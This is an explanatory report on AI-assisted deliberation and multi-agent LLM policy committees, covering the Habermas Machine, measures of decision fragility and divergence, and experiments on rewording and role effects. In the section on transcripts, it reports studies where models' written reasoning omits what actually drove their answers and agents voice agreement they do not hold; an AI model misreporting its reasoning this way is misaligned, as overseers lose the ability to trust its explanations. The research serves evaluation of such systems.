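The method of drafting and revising a joint statement had its best-known test with people. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it with 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom. A typical group of five discussed a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

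1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One model drafted many possible group statements. A second predicted how each person would rank them, and a ranked-choice count of these predictions picked the best few.
3. The participants ranked those statements themselves, and the winner went back to the group.
4. Each person wrote a criticism of the winner. The system drafted revised statements, and the participants ranked again.

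In 75 groups, one extra member acted as a mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were trained for the task but were not professionals. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time. To check that they did not just prefer the later statement, the researchers compared revisions that used the criticisms with new statements that ignored them. Groups ranked the revisions higher.

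Agreement within groups, measured as the gap between the shares for and against a proposal, also rose by about eight percentage points. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read one another's opinions did not move closer together. Agreement also rose in an online assembly of 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population, but the same team ran that replication.

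In groups that disagreed, minorities made up 29% of participants. The machine gave their opinions a weight of 0.29 in its first statements and 0.36 in its revised ones, so it did not simply side with the majority. Even so, participants' own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Critics question the system's goal more than these numbers. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never meant consensus to be the goal of deliberation, so a machine that optimises for consensus may work against the theory that inspired it. Palomo Hernández adds that the choice of goal, the training data and the method of combining preferences all build in a view of what deliberation is for. Another commentary, in Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, says AI should support the human relationships on which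 democratic participation depends. The system's defenders reply in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) that common ground can include a clear statement of what a group still disagrees about.

The machine also does not check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that the machine's predicted rankings may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views, which would make the result unfair to them.

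### Why these results do not transfer to committees without people

One of the Habermas Machine's models simulates voters by predicting how each person will rank the draft statements. The predictions only produce a shortlist. Real people then rank the shortlisted statements, and anyone whose views the model predicted wrongly can object in writing. In a committee of personas, a patient whose views are misrepresented has no chance to object, and the agent that criticises the draft may make the same mistake.

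Success is also harder to establish with personas. When real participants endorse a statement, the designers have the result they wanted, but an endorsement from personas is only a prediction that real people would agree, and somebody still has to test it. Likewise, the eight-point rise in agreement measured changes in people's opinions, whereas five personas can converge on option B without any patient or doctor changing their mind.

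*Habermolt* (2026) describes an intermediate design, in which AI representatives deliberate on behalf of real people. It addresses a limit of mediation, which requires participants to keep reading, writing and returning as a discussion develops. Delegation saves them that effort but gives them fewer chances to correct the system. How much this matters depends on how accurately each representative reflects its person's views, and the best twin in the Brazilian experiment was wrong about nearly one choice in four.

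A health ministry could use personas to draft options and arguments, then ask real patients, doctors and rural residents to rank and criticise them. Without the second step, the ministry could not report that it had consulted the public. KITA AI's designers give the same warning about their own system's output.

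## The difference between plausible, repeatable, stable and correct advice

A minister who receives a committee's advice on health financing usually has only a recommendation and a transcript, with no answer key to mark them against. Four properties of the advice matter, and people easily confuse them:

- Advice is plausible if it reads as coherent, informed and well argued.
- It is repeatable if running exactly the same input again gives the same output.
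- It is stable if the committee gives the same recommendation across repeated runs and harmless variants, which reword or reformat the case but keep every fact, option and constraint the same.
- It is correct if the recommended option really is the best one for the goals that the commission has set.

A reader can judge plausibility from one transcript. Checking repeatability takes a second run, and checking stability takes many runs with different wordings of the question. Checking correctness requires evidence from outside the committee, and if people disagree about the goals, there may be no single correct option.

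A variant is harmless only if it rules out the same options as the original. "Every resident must have insurance within five years" can become "within five years, no resident may be without insurance". But changing "parliament has capped public spending on health" to "parliament hopes to limit public spending on health" is not harmless, because it allows options that the cap rules out.

### Four advisers on one case

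Suppose careful accounting would show that option C, the regulated insurers, is the only design that insures everyone within the spending cap. Option C is then the correct answer, though nobody on the commission knows it yet.

The ministry first runs its committee on a shared commercial service. In the transcript, the doctor concedes that a single insurer would take too long to set up, the economist estimates the cost of the subsidies, and the committee recommends option B. When an official rewords "parliament has capped public spending on health" as "public spending on health is subject to a cap set by parliament", the committee recommends option A instead. Both transcripts are eloquent and plausible, but both recommendations are wrong.

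The ministry then moves the committee to its own machine and uses greedy decoding. The official wording now produces option B every time, word for word, and the reworded sentence produces option A every time. The committee is perfectly repeatable, but rewording the sentence still changes its recommendation, because repeatability concerns a single input. The ministry could have achieved the same repeatability by saving the first answer and returning it whenever somebody submitted the same file. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai showed that a real AI committee can also be repeatable without being stable. Its discussions replayed exactly, but some ended in a different decision when the researchers slightly altered the model's internal numbers.

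A third adviser is stable but always wrong, because it recommends option B however the question is worded. It could be a committee whose members all underestimate the cost of the subsidies, an error that rewording would not remove. The fourth adviser is a spreadsheet that contains the right accounts and prints "C" without giving a reason.

| Adviser | Plausible | Repeatable | Stable | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
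| Committee on a shared service | Yes | No | No | No |
| Same committee, greedy decoding on the ministry's machine | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Adviser that always picks option B | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spreadsheet that prints "C" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A committee can also be stable without being strictly repeatable, if its members word their arguments differently in each run but always choose the same option. A system can be right fairly often without being stable. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reports that a model for reading medical images changed 74% of its predictions under rephrasing, yet was right 78.7% of the time.

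Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, tested single models on 100 everyday and professional choices that have no verifiable answer. They asked each question ten more times at temperature 1. They also swapped the order of the two options, asked which option was worse instead of which was better, and replaced words with close equivalents. At least one of these changes reversed 25 of the 100 recommendations from GPT-5.6 Sol and 81 of those from Llama 3.1 8B; the other five models fell in between. The test is strict, since a single reversal counts as a failure.

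The models' stated confidence poorly predicted which recommendations would fail. One question asked whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat venue. Two models reported 100% confidence and then contradicted themselves, both when asked again and when the question was reworded. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 45% confident about whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, but passed every test.

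Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could pass all their tests on every question. But on 30 further questions for which experts had named the better option in advance, every recommendation that stayed the same under repetition and rewording matched the experts' choice. Stability can therefore be evidence of correctness, though not a guarantee, at least on questions where experts see a clear answer.

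### The decision landscape

The decision landscape is the pattern of recommendations that a committee gives across a case and all its close variants. It is like a map on which each point is a version of the health-financing case, similar versions lie close together, and colour shows the recommended option. A single run gives the colour of one point, but whether the minister can rely on that recommendation depends on the colours of the points around it.

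Suppose two committees both recommend option B on the official wording, and the ministry then tries each of them on 20 harmless variants.

| Committee | Official wording | Variants giving A | Variants giving B | Variants giving C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | B | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Second | B | 7 | 8 | 5 |

The first committee's run lies well inside a region of B, while the second committee's lies where three regions meet. Both could have produced the same transcript on the official wording, so even a careful reader could not tell the two committees apart from their transcripts.

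When a result is close, a small change in one member's scores can change which option leads. In the opening round of the health-financing case, option A averaged 0.40 and option B 0.36. If a rewording leads one of the five members to move 0.10 from A to B, the two options tie at 0.38, and any larger shift puts B ahead. Had the averages been 0.60 and 0.25, one member would have had to move 0.875 to produce a tie, which is more than most members assign to any option. Votes work the same way, since one member can reverse a three-to-two result but it takes three to reverse a unanimous one.

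The risk of a reversal falls quickly as the gap between the top two options grows. Suppose that rewordings change the gap by random amounts, which follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. A rewording would then reverse a gap of 0.04 about 21% of the time, a gap of 0.10 about 2% of the time and a gap of 0.35 practically never.

Single models change their answers most often when they have little preference between the options. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examines a model that judges which of two answers is better. When the researchers reran it with nothing changed, its verdict changed on 43.4% of the prompts where it had no preference in a separate run, but on about 4% to 6% of those where its preference was strongest. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), small edits to French questions changed models' answers mostly where the two most likely answers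 had nearly equal probabilities.

Whether advice appears stable can depend on how the question is reworded. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) asked models whether an automatic checker could verify various conditions. GPT-4o's labels for borderline cases hardly changed when another model paraphrased the conditions. Putting the same conditions into fixed neutral templates changed 44% of its borderline labels and 7% of its clear ones. A ministry that tests only one kind of rewording may therefore miss cases where another kind would change the advice.

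A wide final margin in a committee can be misleading, because discussion may turn an early near-tie into unanimity. Suppose the rural official is undecided in the first round and goes along with whichever colleague speaks most persuasively about clinics, and the others then follow. The final vote is five to nothing, but a different first message could have produced the same margin for another option. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai found that a single word can be enough to change what follows. When they intervened repeatedly at a few chosen tokens, the subsequent text changed in about 12% of trials where the choice of token was nearly tied and in none where it was clear-cut. The ministry therefore has to run the neighbouring versions to find out how close the committee came to another result.

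### Measuring decision fragility

Decision fragility is the share of variants that do not give the most common recommendation:

fragility = 1 − (variants giving the most common recommendation ÷ all variants)

The second committee above recommended option B on 8 of the 20 variants, A on 7 and C on 5, so

fragility = 1 − 8 ÷ 20 = 0.60

Option B is still the most common recommendation, but 60% of the wordings led to a different option. If two officials each picked a different wording at random, they would receive conflicting advice 69% of the time. Fragility, the share of wordings that don't lead to the most common recommendation, is 0 when all wordings agree and cannot exceed two-thirds with three options, so 0.60 is close to the worst possible result.

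*Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) instead measures agreement, for single models, as the share of paraphrases that give the most common answer. That share would be 0.40 here. The paper uses greedy decoding so that random sampling cannot cause the differences between answers. On a shared service, the ministry would have to run every wording several times, or it might attribute to the wording differences that would have appeared even if the wording stayed the same.

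A split of 12, 8 and 0 has the same fragility as one of 12, 4 and 4, although only the first committee has ruled out an option. Fragility also does not show whether the official wording gave the most common recommendation. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) measures that separately as the share of questions on which the answer to the original wording differs from the majority answer across paraphrases.

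A small sample can also make a committee look safer than it is. If 14% of possible harmless wordings led the committee to choose a different option, a random sample of 20 wordings would contain none of them about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ = 0.05).

### Measuring divergence between runs

Fragility compares only the final recommendations. The divergence rate, λ, describes how quickly runs move apart along the way. Shimao and colleagues run the same committee many times and record its average preferences after every round. For each round t, they calculate

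D(t) = mean distance between two runs' average preferences, taken over all pairs of runs

The distance between two runs is the straight-line distance between their averages. If the averages for options A, B and C are 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24 in one run and 0.43, 0.34 and 0.23 in another, the distance is √(0.03² + 0.02² + 0.01²) = 0.037. Twenty runs give 190 pairs.

The researchers then take the natural logarithm of D(t), plot it against the round number from round 3 to round 20, and fit a straight line. The slope of the line is λ. A straight line on this plot means that the distance grows by the same percentage every round, so

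growth over 17 rounds = exp(17λ)

| λ | Growth over 17 rounds | Rounds needed to double |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 | 1.5 times | 32 |
| 0.054 | 2.5 times | 13 |
| 0.095 | 5 times | 7 |

These are roughly the values that Shimao and colleagues estimated for three designs of committee on a health-financing case.

λ gives the speed of separation, not its size. Suppose one committee's runs are 0.02 apart at round 3 and λ is 0.095. By round 20 they are 0.10 apart. If another committee's runs are already 0.20 apart at round 3 and λ is 0.022, they end 0.29 apart. The second committee has the lower λ, but its runs differ almost three times as much. If a committee's runs had scattered completely before round 3, λ could even be zero.

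The distance between two runs also has an upper limit of √2, or about 1.41, because the three preferences add up to 1. Runs that start 0.10 apart and separate at λ = 0.095 would reach this limit after 28 rounds, so their separation has to slow down before then. Fitting the line over a longer discussion would give a lower λ for the same committee.

A positive λ does not prove that a committee is chaotic in the mathematical sense, which requires a deterministic system in which even arbitrarily close starting points move apart. Small random differences can produce the same slope without chaos. If all runs started from the same point and their averages then drifted by independent random steps, D(t) would grow as the square root of t. A line fitted to that curve over rounds 3 to 20 has a slope of about 0.05, close to the middle value in the table. Shimao and colleagues therefore describe their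 use of the term "chaos" as empirical and λ as an index of instability.

The decision can stay the same even when λ is positive. In this example, the distance between two runs grows tenfold, which corresponds to a λ of 0.14, but both runs favour option A throughout.

| | Run 1 (A, B, C) | Run 2 (A, B, C) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 3 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.68, 0.21, 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Round 20 | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.25 |

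Two runs with averages of 0.40, 0.39, 0.21 and 0.39, 0.40, 0.21 are only 0.014 apart, yet they favour different options. In one of Shimao and colleagues' committees, λ was 0.03 and all 20 runs reached the same decision. A ministry that wants to know whether its advice would change should therefore check fragility first, then use λ to find out which features of the committee make its runs diverge.

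### Why reading the transcript cannot settle the matter

A reader can infer stability from the reasons stated in a transcript only if those reasons produced the verdict. For example, if the committee chose option B because option A would break the spending cap, then rewording the question without changing the cap should not change the verdict. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it correctly describes what led a model to its answer.

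*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on the step-by-step reasoning that models write before answering. In one experiment, researchers put the correct multiple-choice option in the same position every time. The models often followed the pattern, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their explanations never mentioned it. In another, researchers added a suggested answer to the prompt, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. A harmless variant changes details like the order of the options, so a committee's verdict could depend on that order without any member saying so.

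Barez and colleagues cite a warning that tests with planted hints can exaggerate how unfaithful a model's written reasoning is, and they accept that on hard tasks a model may be unable to reach its answer without the written steps. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) sums up earlier studies as finding that models trained to reason are more faithful than others but "far from perfect". A committee member's message is much shorter than a full chain of reasoning, so it can leave out even more of what mattered.

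Even where the written steps influence the answer, readers struggle to tell which ones mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted models' solutions to mathematics problems 50 times from each step and counted how often the restarts reached the same final answer. One solution contained two sentences raising the possibility of an error. The first had no effect on the probability of the final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the solutions identified the important steps somewhat better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of what was achievable. The doctor's remark about village clinics might also have decided the health-financing case or changed nothing, and the ministry could find out by restarting the discussion many times from just before the remark.

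In a committee, a member may settle on an answer before writing any argument for it. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) made agents answer immediately after reading their colleagues' messages. Among agents that went on to change their answers, between 48.5% and 65.4%, depending on the model, already gave the new answer at this stage. When agents reconsidered alone, the figures were between 12.6% and 35.4%. The reasons agents wrote after reading their colleagues' messages therefore often elaborated a choice they had already made. A colleague's reasoning still generally influenced agents more than the bare answer did. But the reasons an agent gives for changing its answer are weak evidence of what caused the change.

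Agreement in a transcript can be equally misleading. Batra and colleagues found that unanimous wrong answers were 3 to 7 percentage points more common after debate than after solitary reflection. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked agents for facts that depend on an unstated intermediate step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. Scripted colleagues then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. In three of the four models tested, agents that gave in still clearly represented the original step, here Spain, in their internal activations. Ni and Zou caution that an agent can represent a premise without believing it, but conclude that stated consensus can overstate agreement.

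An official can still use the transcript to check the economist's sums or notice that nobody mentioned the five-year deadline, whether or not those points produced the recommendation. But to test the claim that option B won because of the spending cap, the official has to raise the cap enough to make option A affordable and run the committee again. If the committee still recommends option B, the cap alone does not explain the recommendation, however often the members mentioned it.

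## What experiments on stability have found

Few researchers have run an AI committee on many close versions of the same case. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) ran the most direct test, reported in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, which they first released in March 2026 as *Chaotic Dynamics in Multi-LLM Deliberation*. They gave 12 policy cases to committees of five agents, which discussed each case for 20 rounds and then voted.

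The experiments used two settings. In the controlled setting, the researchers ran the committee on their own hardware with greedy decoding and fixed every source of randomness, so only a change in the text of the case could change the discussion. In the commercial setting, they submitted the same case about 20 times to companies' online services at temperature zero. This shows what an ordinary customer would experience, but any differences between runs come from inside the service, and outsiders cannot control them.

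### Harmless rewordings in the controlled setting

Each case had 20 versions: the original, ten rephrasings by a language model, and nine that changed only the formatting. The researchers checked by hand that every version kept the same numbers, options and constraints.

Rerunning an identical version reproduced all 20 rounds exactly. When the wording changed, the discussions diverged, and in many cases the committee ended with a different recommendation. The divergence rate λ, the speed at which the runs' average preferences separate, was positive in nearly all the cases, whether or not the members had roles. Decision fragility, the share of versions that depart from the most common recommendation, was especially high for health financing, universal or targeted income payments, carbon pricing and the ranking of social-media posts.

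In the health-financing case, the discussions diverged even when only the formatting differed. It is harder to argue that a formatting change shifted the meaning slightly than that a rephrased sentence did.

To find out whether discussion caused the instability, Shimao and colleagues also had the same members judge each version once without discussion. Fragility was often lower, especially for health financing, income payments and carbon pricing, though not in every case. These independent judgments also varied with the wording, so some of the instability did not come from discussion. But because the model, the machine and the wordings were the same in both conditions, the comparison is the study's best evidence that discussion tends to enlarge small differences.

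Repetition alone might also push members' answers apart, since members who discuss a case for 20 rounds also answer it 20 times. A stricter control would make each member reconsider just as often without reading the others' messages. Batra and colleagues used such a control in their debates. Jang and colleagues used a similar one and found that, in five of six models, agents that saw only their own earlier messages ended with nearly the same average split as agents that debated. Some of the apparent effect of discussion may therefore come from members rereading their own messages.

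### Identical runs on commercial services

In the commercial setting, Shimao and colleagues varied two features of the committee. Members either had roles (a chair and mandates for welfare, rights, equity and security) or had none, and they ran either on five copies of GPT-4.1-mini or on a mix of models from different developers. These are the values of λ for the health-financing case at temperature zero:

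| | Without roles | With roles |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 0.022 | 0.054 |
| Mixed models | 0.095 | 0.052 |

All four are positive, so the runs moved apart even though their inputs were identical. Adding roles to the copies raised λ by 0.032, and mixing the models raised it by 0.073. If the two effects simply added up, a mixed committee with roles would have

λ = 0.022 + 0.032 + 0.073 = 0.127

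and the distance between its runs would grow almost ninefold from round 3 to round 20. The measured value was 0.052, which corresponds to growth of about 2.4 times.

Shimao and colleagues conclude that roles, models and the rules of discussion interact, but they do not identify how. One possible explanation is that roles affect the two kinds of committee differently. Copies of one model tend to agree from the start. On an immigration case, for example, committees without roles had a majority in the first round of every run. Roles create disagreement among the copies, and later rounds can resolve it in different ways. Models from different developers may disagree even without roles, and a fixed mandate could then keep each one to its initial position.

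The way λ was measured could also explain the result. The fit for λ begins at round 3, and if the runs of the mixed committee with roles were already far apart by then, they had less room left to diverge.

Chance may also play a part, because λ is a noisy estimate. On the immigration case, committees with roles had a λ of 0.040 at a temperature of 0.0001 and 0.088 at 0.00001, even though the two settings are practically the same. That gap is slightly larger than the one between the two mixed committees in the table. The shortfall from 0.127 is larger and harder to attribute to chance, but it comes from a single case with about 20 runs per committee.

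### From diverging discussions to different decisions

In the immigration case, divergence between runs changed which policy the committee recommended. The options were a humanitarian rule, a balanced points system, and a rule built on deterrence and verification. With roles, 9 of 20 identical runs at temperature zero departed from the most common decision, compared with none without roles.

Changing the temperature made little difference. At each of eight settings from 0 to 0.7, between 8 and 11 of the 20 runs with roles departed from the most common decision. Without roles, only one run did so across all eight settings. Setting the temperature to zero would not have made a ministry's committee predictable, and redesigning the roles would have helped more.

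GPT-4.1-mini also varies when it works alone. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used it to judge answers in repeated trials and measured a verdict reversal rate of 13.9% at temperature 1 and 7.9% at temperature zero. Judging answers is a different task, so these rates can't be compared directly with the committee's, but they show that the service itself produces small differences, which a discussion can then enlarge. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) points to rounding errors as one source of these differences.

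Roles raised λ on the immigration case for all five models that Shimao and colleagues tried, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok-3, but they did not raise it in every policy case. The next table gives λ for committees of GPT-4.1-mini copies at temperature zero.

| Case | With roles | Without roles |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration: humanitarian, points or deterrence rule | 0.084 | 0.005 |
| Immigration: police cooperation with enforcement | 0.020 | 0.022 |
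| Health: financing | 0.054 | 0.022 |
| Health: most lives, most life-years or a lottery | 0.045 | 0.024 |
| Income: universal or targeted payments | 0.054 | 0.031 |
| Income: work requirements | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| Climate: carbon tax, permit trading or regulation | 0.043 | 0.049 |
| Climate: dividing an adaptation budget | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Speech: remove, label or leave content | 0.030 | 0.016 |
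| Speech: how platforms rank posts | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| AI: open or restricted release of models | 0.003 | 0.014 |
| AI: mandatory or voluntary audits | 0.039 | 0.027 |

Roles raised λ in six cases, lowered it in five and made practically no difference in one. λ averaged 0.037 with roles and 0.025 without. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that roles make committees unstable. They clearly made the committee unstable on the immigration case, so a ministry would have to test its own committee.

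Shimao and colleagues also ran the immigration case once in each of six phrasings on the commercial service. Four runs ended with the humanitarian rule and two with the points system. This result adds little to the controlled experiment, because decisions varied at least as much when a single phrasing was rerun.

### The chair

To find out which roles mattered, the researchers removed one mandate at a time. The agent stayed in the committee and still voted, but its prompt no longer gave it a task. The results for the immigration case, with 20 runs per row, were:

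| Mandate removed | λ | Runs departing from the most common decision | Typical round of first majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.084 | 9 | 2 |
| Chair | 0.030 | 0 | 16 |
| Equity | 0.041 | 5 | 2 |
| Welfare | 0.068 | 6 | 2 |
| Rights | 0.071 | 10 | 2 |
| Security | 0.082 | 9 | 2 |

Without the chair's mandate, the committee took far longer to form a majority but made the same decision every time. The chair's instructions had been to move the others towards a reasoned consensus without favouring any outcome in advance. The chair changed its preferred option 2.8 times per run on average. Every other member averaged less than one change per run, and the member for rights averaged 0.1.

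A chair like this can act as a swing voter. If the other four members split two against two and seldom change sides, the chair decides the outcome, and a small difference in an early message could change which side it joins. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't prove it, because removing the mandate also shortened the prompt and left the fifth member to answer as the model would by default.

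In the health-financing case, removing the chair's mandate also reduced λ the most, while removing any of the other mandates had almost no effect or raised it. Removing the chair's mandate lowered λ in all five cases tested, but the effect was strong only in these two. Nobody measured whether the advice got better or worse, so a ministry would still need to find out what it loses by removing the mandate, since a chair may usefully sum up the discussion and challenge weak arguments.

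### Shorter memory

Each member's prompt normally included the latest 15 messages, or three full rounds. When Shimao and colleagues cut this to three messages, λ fell in all four cases they tested: health financing, carbon pricing, the ranking of posts and the release of AI models. Cutting it to a single message lowered λ on immigration and carbon pricing.

This suggests that small differences grow partly because members keep reusing old arguments. If the doctor mentions village clinics in one run and waiting lists in another, the other members can quote and answer that remark for three rounds. A shorter memory removes the remark from the prompts sooner.

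Cutting the earlier messages removes a member's own along with everyone else's, so it does not show which of them matter. It also shortens the prompts, and replacing the old messages with neutral text of the same length would show whether the effect came from the arguments or the amount of text. The reported effect is on λ, which can fall without any change in how often the decision differs between runs. On the immigration case, removing the rights mandate lowered λ slightly, but one more run departed from the most common decision.

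### A single changed word

In November 2026, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai published a follow-up that looked for the point at which a discussion begins to change. They used a health-financing case without roles and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model whose internal state they could alter. They first replayed a discussion exactly, then replayed it again while altering the model's internal state as it generated one token, and checked whether any of the next ten tokens differed.

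Researchers compared tokens where the model's two best candidates had nearly equal scores with tokens where the winner was clear. The text changed in 604 of 5,120 trials (11.8%) at the near-ties and in none of 2,560 at the clear choices. These totals include control trials in which the researchers changed nothing. In the other trials, they altered the model's internal state, and the results depended on the size of the alteration relative to the size of that state.

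| Size of alteration | Text changed at near-ties | Text changed at clear choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.1 | 142 of 3,200 (4%) | 0 of 1,600 |
| 0.3 | 128 of 640 (20%) | 0 of 320 |
| 1.0 | 334 of 640 (52%) | 0 of 320 |

An alteration designed to narrow the gap between the two candidates changed the text in 43% of trials, while one that widened the gap did so in 2.5%. This is good evidence that the near-tie itself made the text easy to change. The contrast between near-ties and clear choices also held for words instead of punctuation, in five other policy cases, and in a smaller version of the model. In the five cases, the text changed in 14.9% of trials at near-ties and 0.2% at clear choices.

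Most changed words do not affect the decision. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai selected 15 of the altered discussions and let the committee finish them. The text still differed from the original in all 15, but the members' preferences or decision changed in only four, and three ended with a different final decision. When they continued 16 discussions without changes, all 16 reproduced the original exactly.

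The 15 discussions were a selected set in which the text had already changed, not a representative sample of tokens or discussions, so the three reversals do not mean that a changed word has a 20% chance of reversing a decision. The larger figure, 604 of 5,120, also has a narrow base, since it comes from repeated interventions on only ten tokens in five messages. The alterations were artificial, and the largest were as big as the internal state, so the experiment does not estimate how often rounding errors or rewordings would change a real committee's text. It also does not estimate how often the committee's advice is right. The researchers did not run a single model under matching conditions, so the experiment does not show whether a committee is more fragile than a single model.

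### How strong the evidence is

The controlled experiment shows that a committee can be perfectly repeatable and still change its recommendation when someone rewords the case. One clear example would be enough to show this, and the study has several. The study is much weaker evidence of how common the problem is.

Shimao and colleagues designed the options in their cases to be about equally attractive. This makes reversals more likely, so the benchmark probably overstates the instability a ministry would see across all its questions. But ministries seldom need advice when one option is obviously best.

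The two papers share two authors, and no other group appears to have repeated either experiment. Most of the commercial runs used GPT-4.1-mini, and the follow-up used a model with seven billion parameters. Both are far weaker than the models available in late 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6, probably the strongest model in the comparison across developers, had a λ of 0.063 with roles, between the values for GPT-4.1 and Grok-3. Some committees completed fewer than 20 runs (Grok-3 finished 16), and the stored files do not fully record why runs failed.

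Neither paper measures the quality of the decisions. λ and fragility do not distinguish a committee that switches between two equally good health insurance designs, which is a nuisance to the minister, from a committee that switches between a workable design and one that breaks the spending cap, which is dangerous.

The closest independent evidence comes from an experiment on song recommendations. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave agents the titles and lyrics of 48 new songs and asked which they would recommend. For each of 13 models, they set up 16 separate populations of 720 agents, who chose one after another and could see how many recommendations each song already had. In eight of the 16, agents also saw the most recommended songs listed first. A further population chose without seeing any counts.

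When agents chose independently, two halves of the population recommended almost the same songs. With every model, different songs succeeded in different populations once agents could see the counts. The choices of the first 30 agents usually predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to independent agents did. As in the policy committees, feedback turned small early differences into different collective results. This study includes a matched comparison with independent choices, which the November follow-up lacks.

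The study also gives some reason to expect improvement. Models that reason before answering were about half as unpredictable as the others, and unpredictability fell as models' scores on a general capability index rose (a rank correlation of −0.73 when the songs were also ordered by count). In that condition, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people in an earlier, similar experiment. But the agents saw only counts and never exchanged arguments. Hashemi and colleagues warn that harder tasks and direct communication could make even strong models more susceptible.

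*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports that its simulations differed even at temperature zero, where token choice was not random. The paper attributes this to the agents' names, which varied between simulations, and says that repeated interaction can preserve or amplify even such small differences.

### Models of late 2026

Most tests of current models have examined one model at a time. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini Flash 3.6, to score 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days. The two scores from the same day had opposite signs in less than 1% of cases for the Claude models and almost 4% for Gemini.

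The chatbots' judgments were much more consistent than the immigration committee's decisions, but their questions were also easier to answer consistently. A chatbot's score can move from −4 to −2 and still be negative, whereas the committee had to pick one of three options that the designers had made nearly equal. The chatbots' scores were also less stable on close or contested items. For the reshaping of the federal judiciary, they covered the whole scale from −5 to +5.

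Vasilyev also noticed that changes in the companies' services during the month shifted the judgments of three of the systems underlying the configurations, and users could see little or no sign of it. Neither paper on committees covers this problem. A ministry that tested its committee in September could be using one that judges differently in October without knowing it.

Current agents can be erratic on longer tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks under identical conditions and found that the result varied on 18% of them for GPT-Sol and 46% for Sonnet. The average score hardly changed, because better results on some runs offset worse results on others.

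All of this evidence is indirect, as no published study appears to have run a policy committee of late-2026 models many times on harmless variants of a case.

### Why members of other committees hardly move

In several simulations, agents almost never changed their minds. In the discussions of US export controls, no agent changed its recorded stance. *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) had twelve agents play the jury from the film *12 Angry Men*, and 17 of 18 runs ended without a verdict. Juries running on GPT-4o averaged about one changed vote per run. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6, on 50 opinion questions. Agents ended with the option they had started with in 92% to 97% of comparisons.

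The immigration committee was unstable even though its members rarely changed their preferred options. Together, the five members did so about 4.2 times per run, or in about 4% of their 95 chances between the first round and the twentieth. They were nearly as rigid as the members in Qian's two-member debates, who switched in 4% to 5% of turns.

The difference comes from how long the discussion lasts and who switches. Each member in Qian's two-member debates replied only twice, so even a member with the same tendency to switch would usually end with the position it started with. The immigration committee's discussion lasted 20 rounds, and most of the switches came from the chair, whose vote could decide the outcome. The recommendation can therefore vary from run to run even when four members never change their positions.

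Prompts also affect how often agents change their positions. In Jang and colleagues' debates with GPT-6-sol, about half of the agents changed sides over three rounds when the prompt did not repeat their starting position. Adding one line that restated it sharply reduced the switching. Ersoz's jurors had detailed personas, most of them with an assigned first vote. Qian's members could see everyone's initial answers throughout, while the prompts in Shimao and colleagues' committees no longer included the opening arguments after a few rounds.

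But a committee can be stable even if its members often change position. On six of seven questions, Jang's groups ended with a similar average split whether all the agents had started on one side, all on the other, or half on each. The agents moved towards a position that the model seemed to favour. If that also happens in policy committees, shortening the members' memory could make them less likely to keep their first views and make the final recommendation more predictable, because every run would move towards the same position.

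Rigid members bring a different risk. If no member changes its answer, the recommendation is just a count of the first answers, and any instability in them carries over into the result. Ersoz's one exception shows that rigid members do not guarantee a consistent outcome. When he ran the same jury three times on Llama-4-Scout without assigning first votes, two runs ended in deadlock and the third in acquittal.

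## Whether stability is the right thing to demand

A committee that changes its recommendation when someone rewords the case has a defect only if good advice ought to survive rewording. Shimao and colleagues think it should, and would withhold trust until a committee's decision landscape proves "stable, not merely plausible". The argument for this requirement runs:

1. Advice should depend only on what bears on the case.
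2. A harmless variant changes nothing that bears on the case.
3. If a harmless variant changes the recommendation, the reasons in the transcript do not explain the recommendation.
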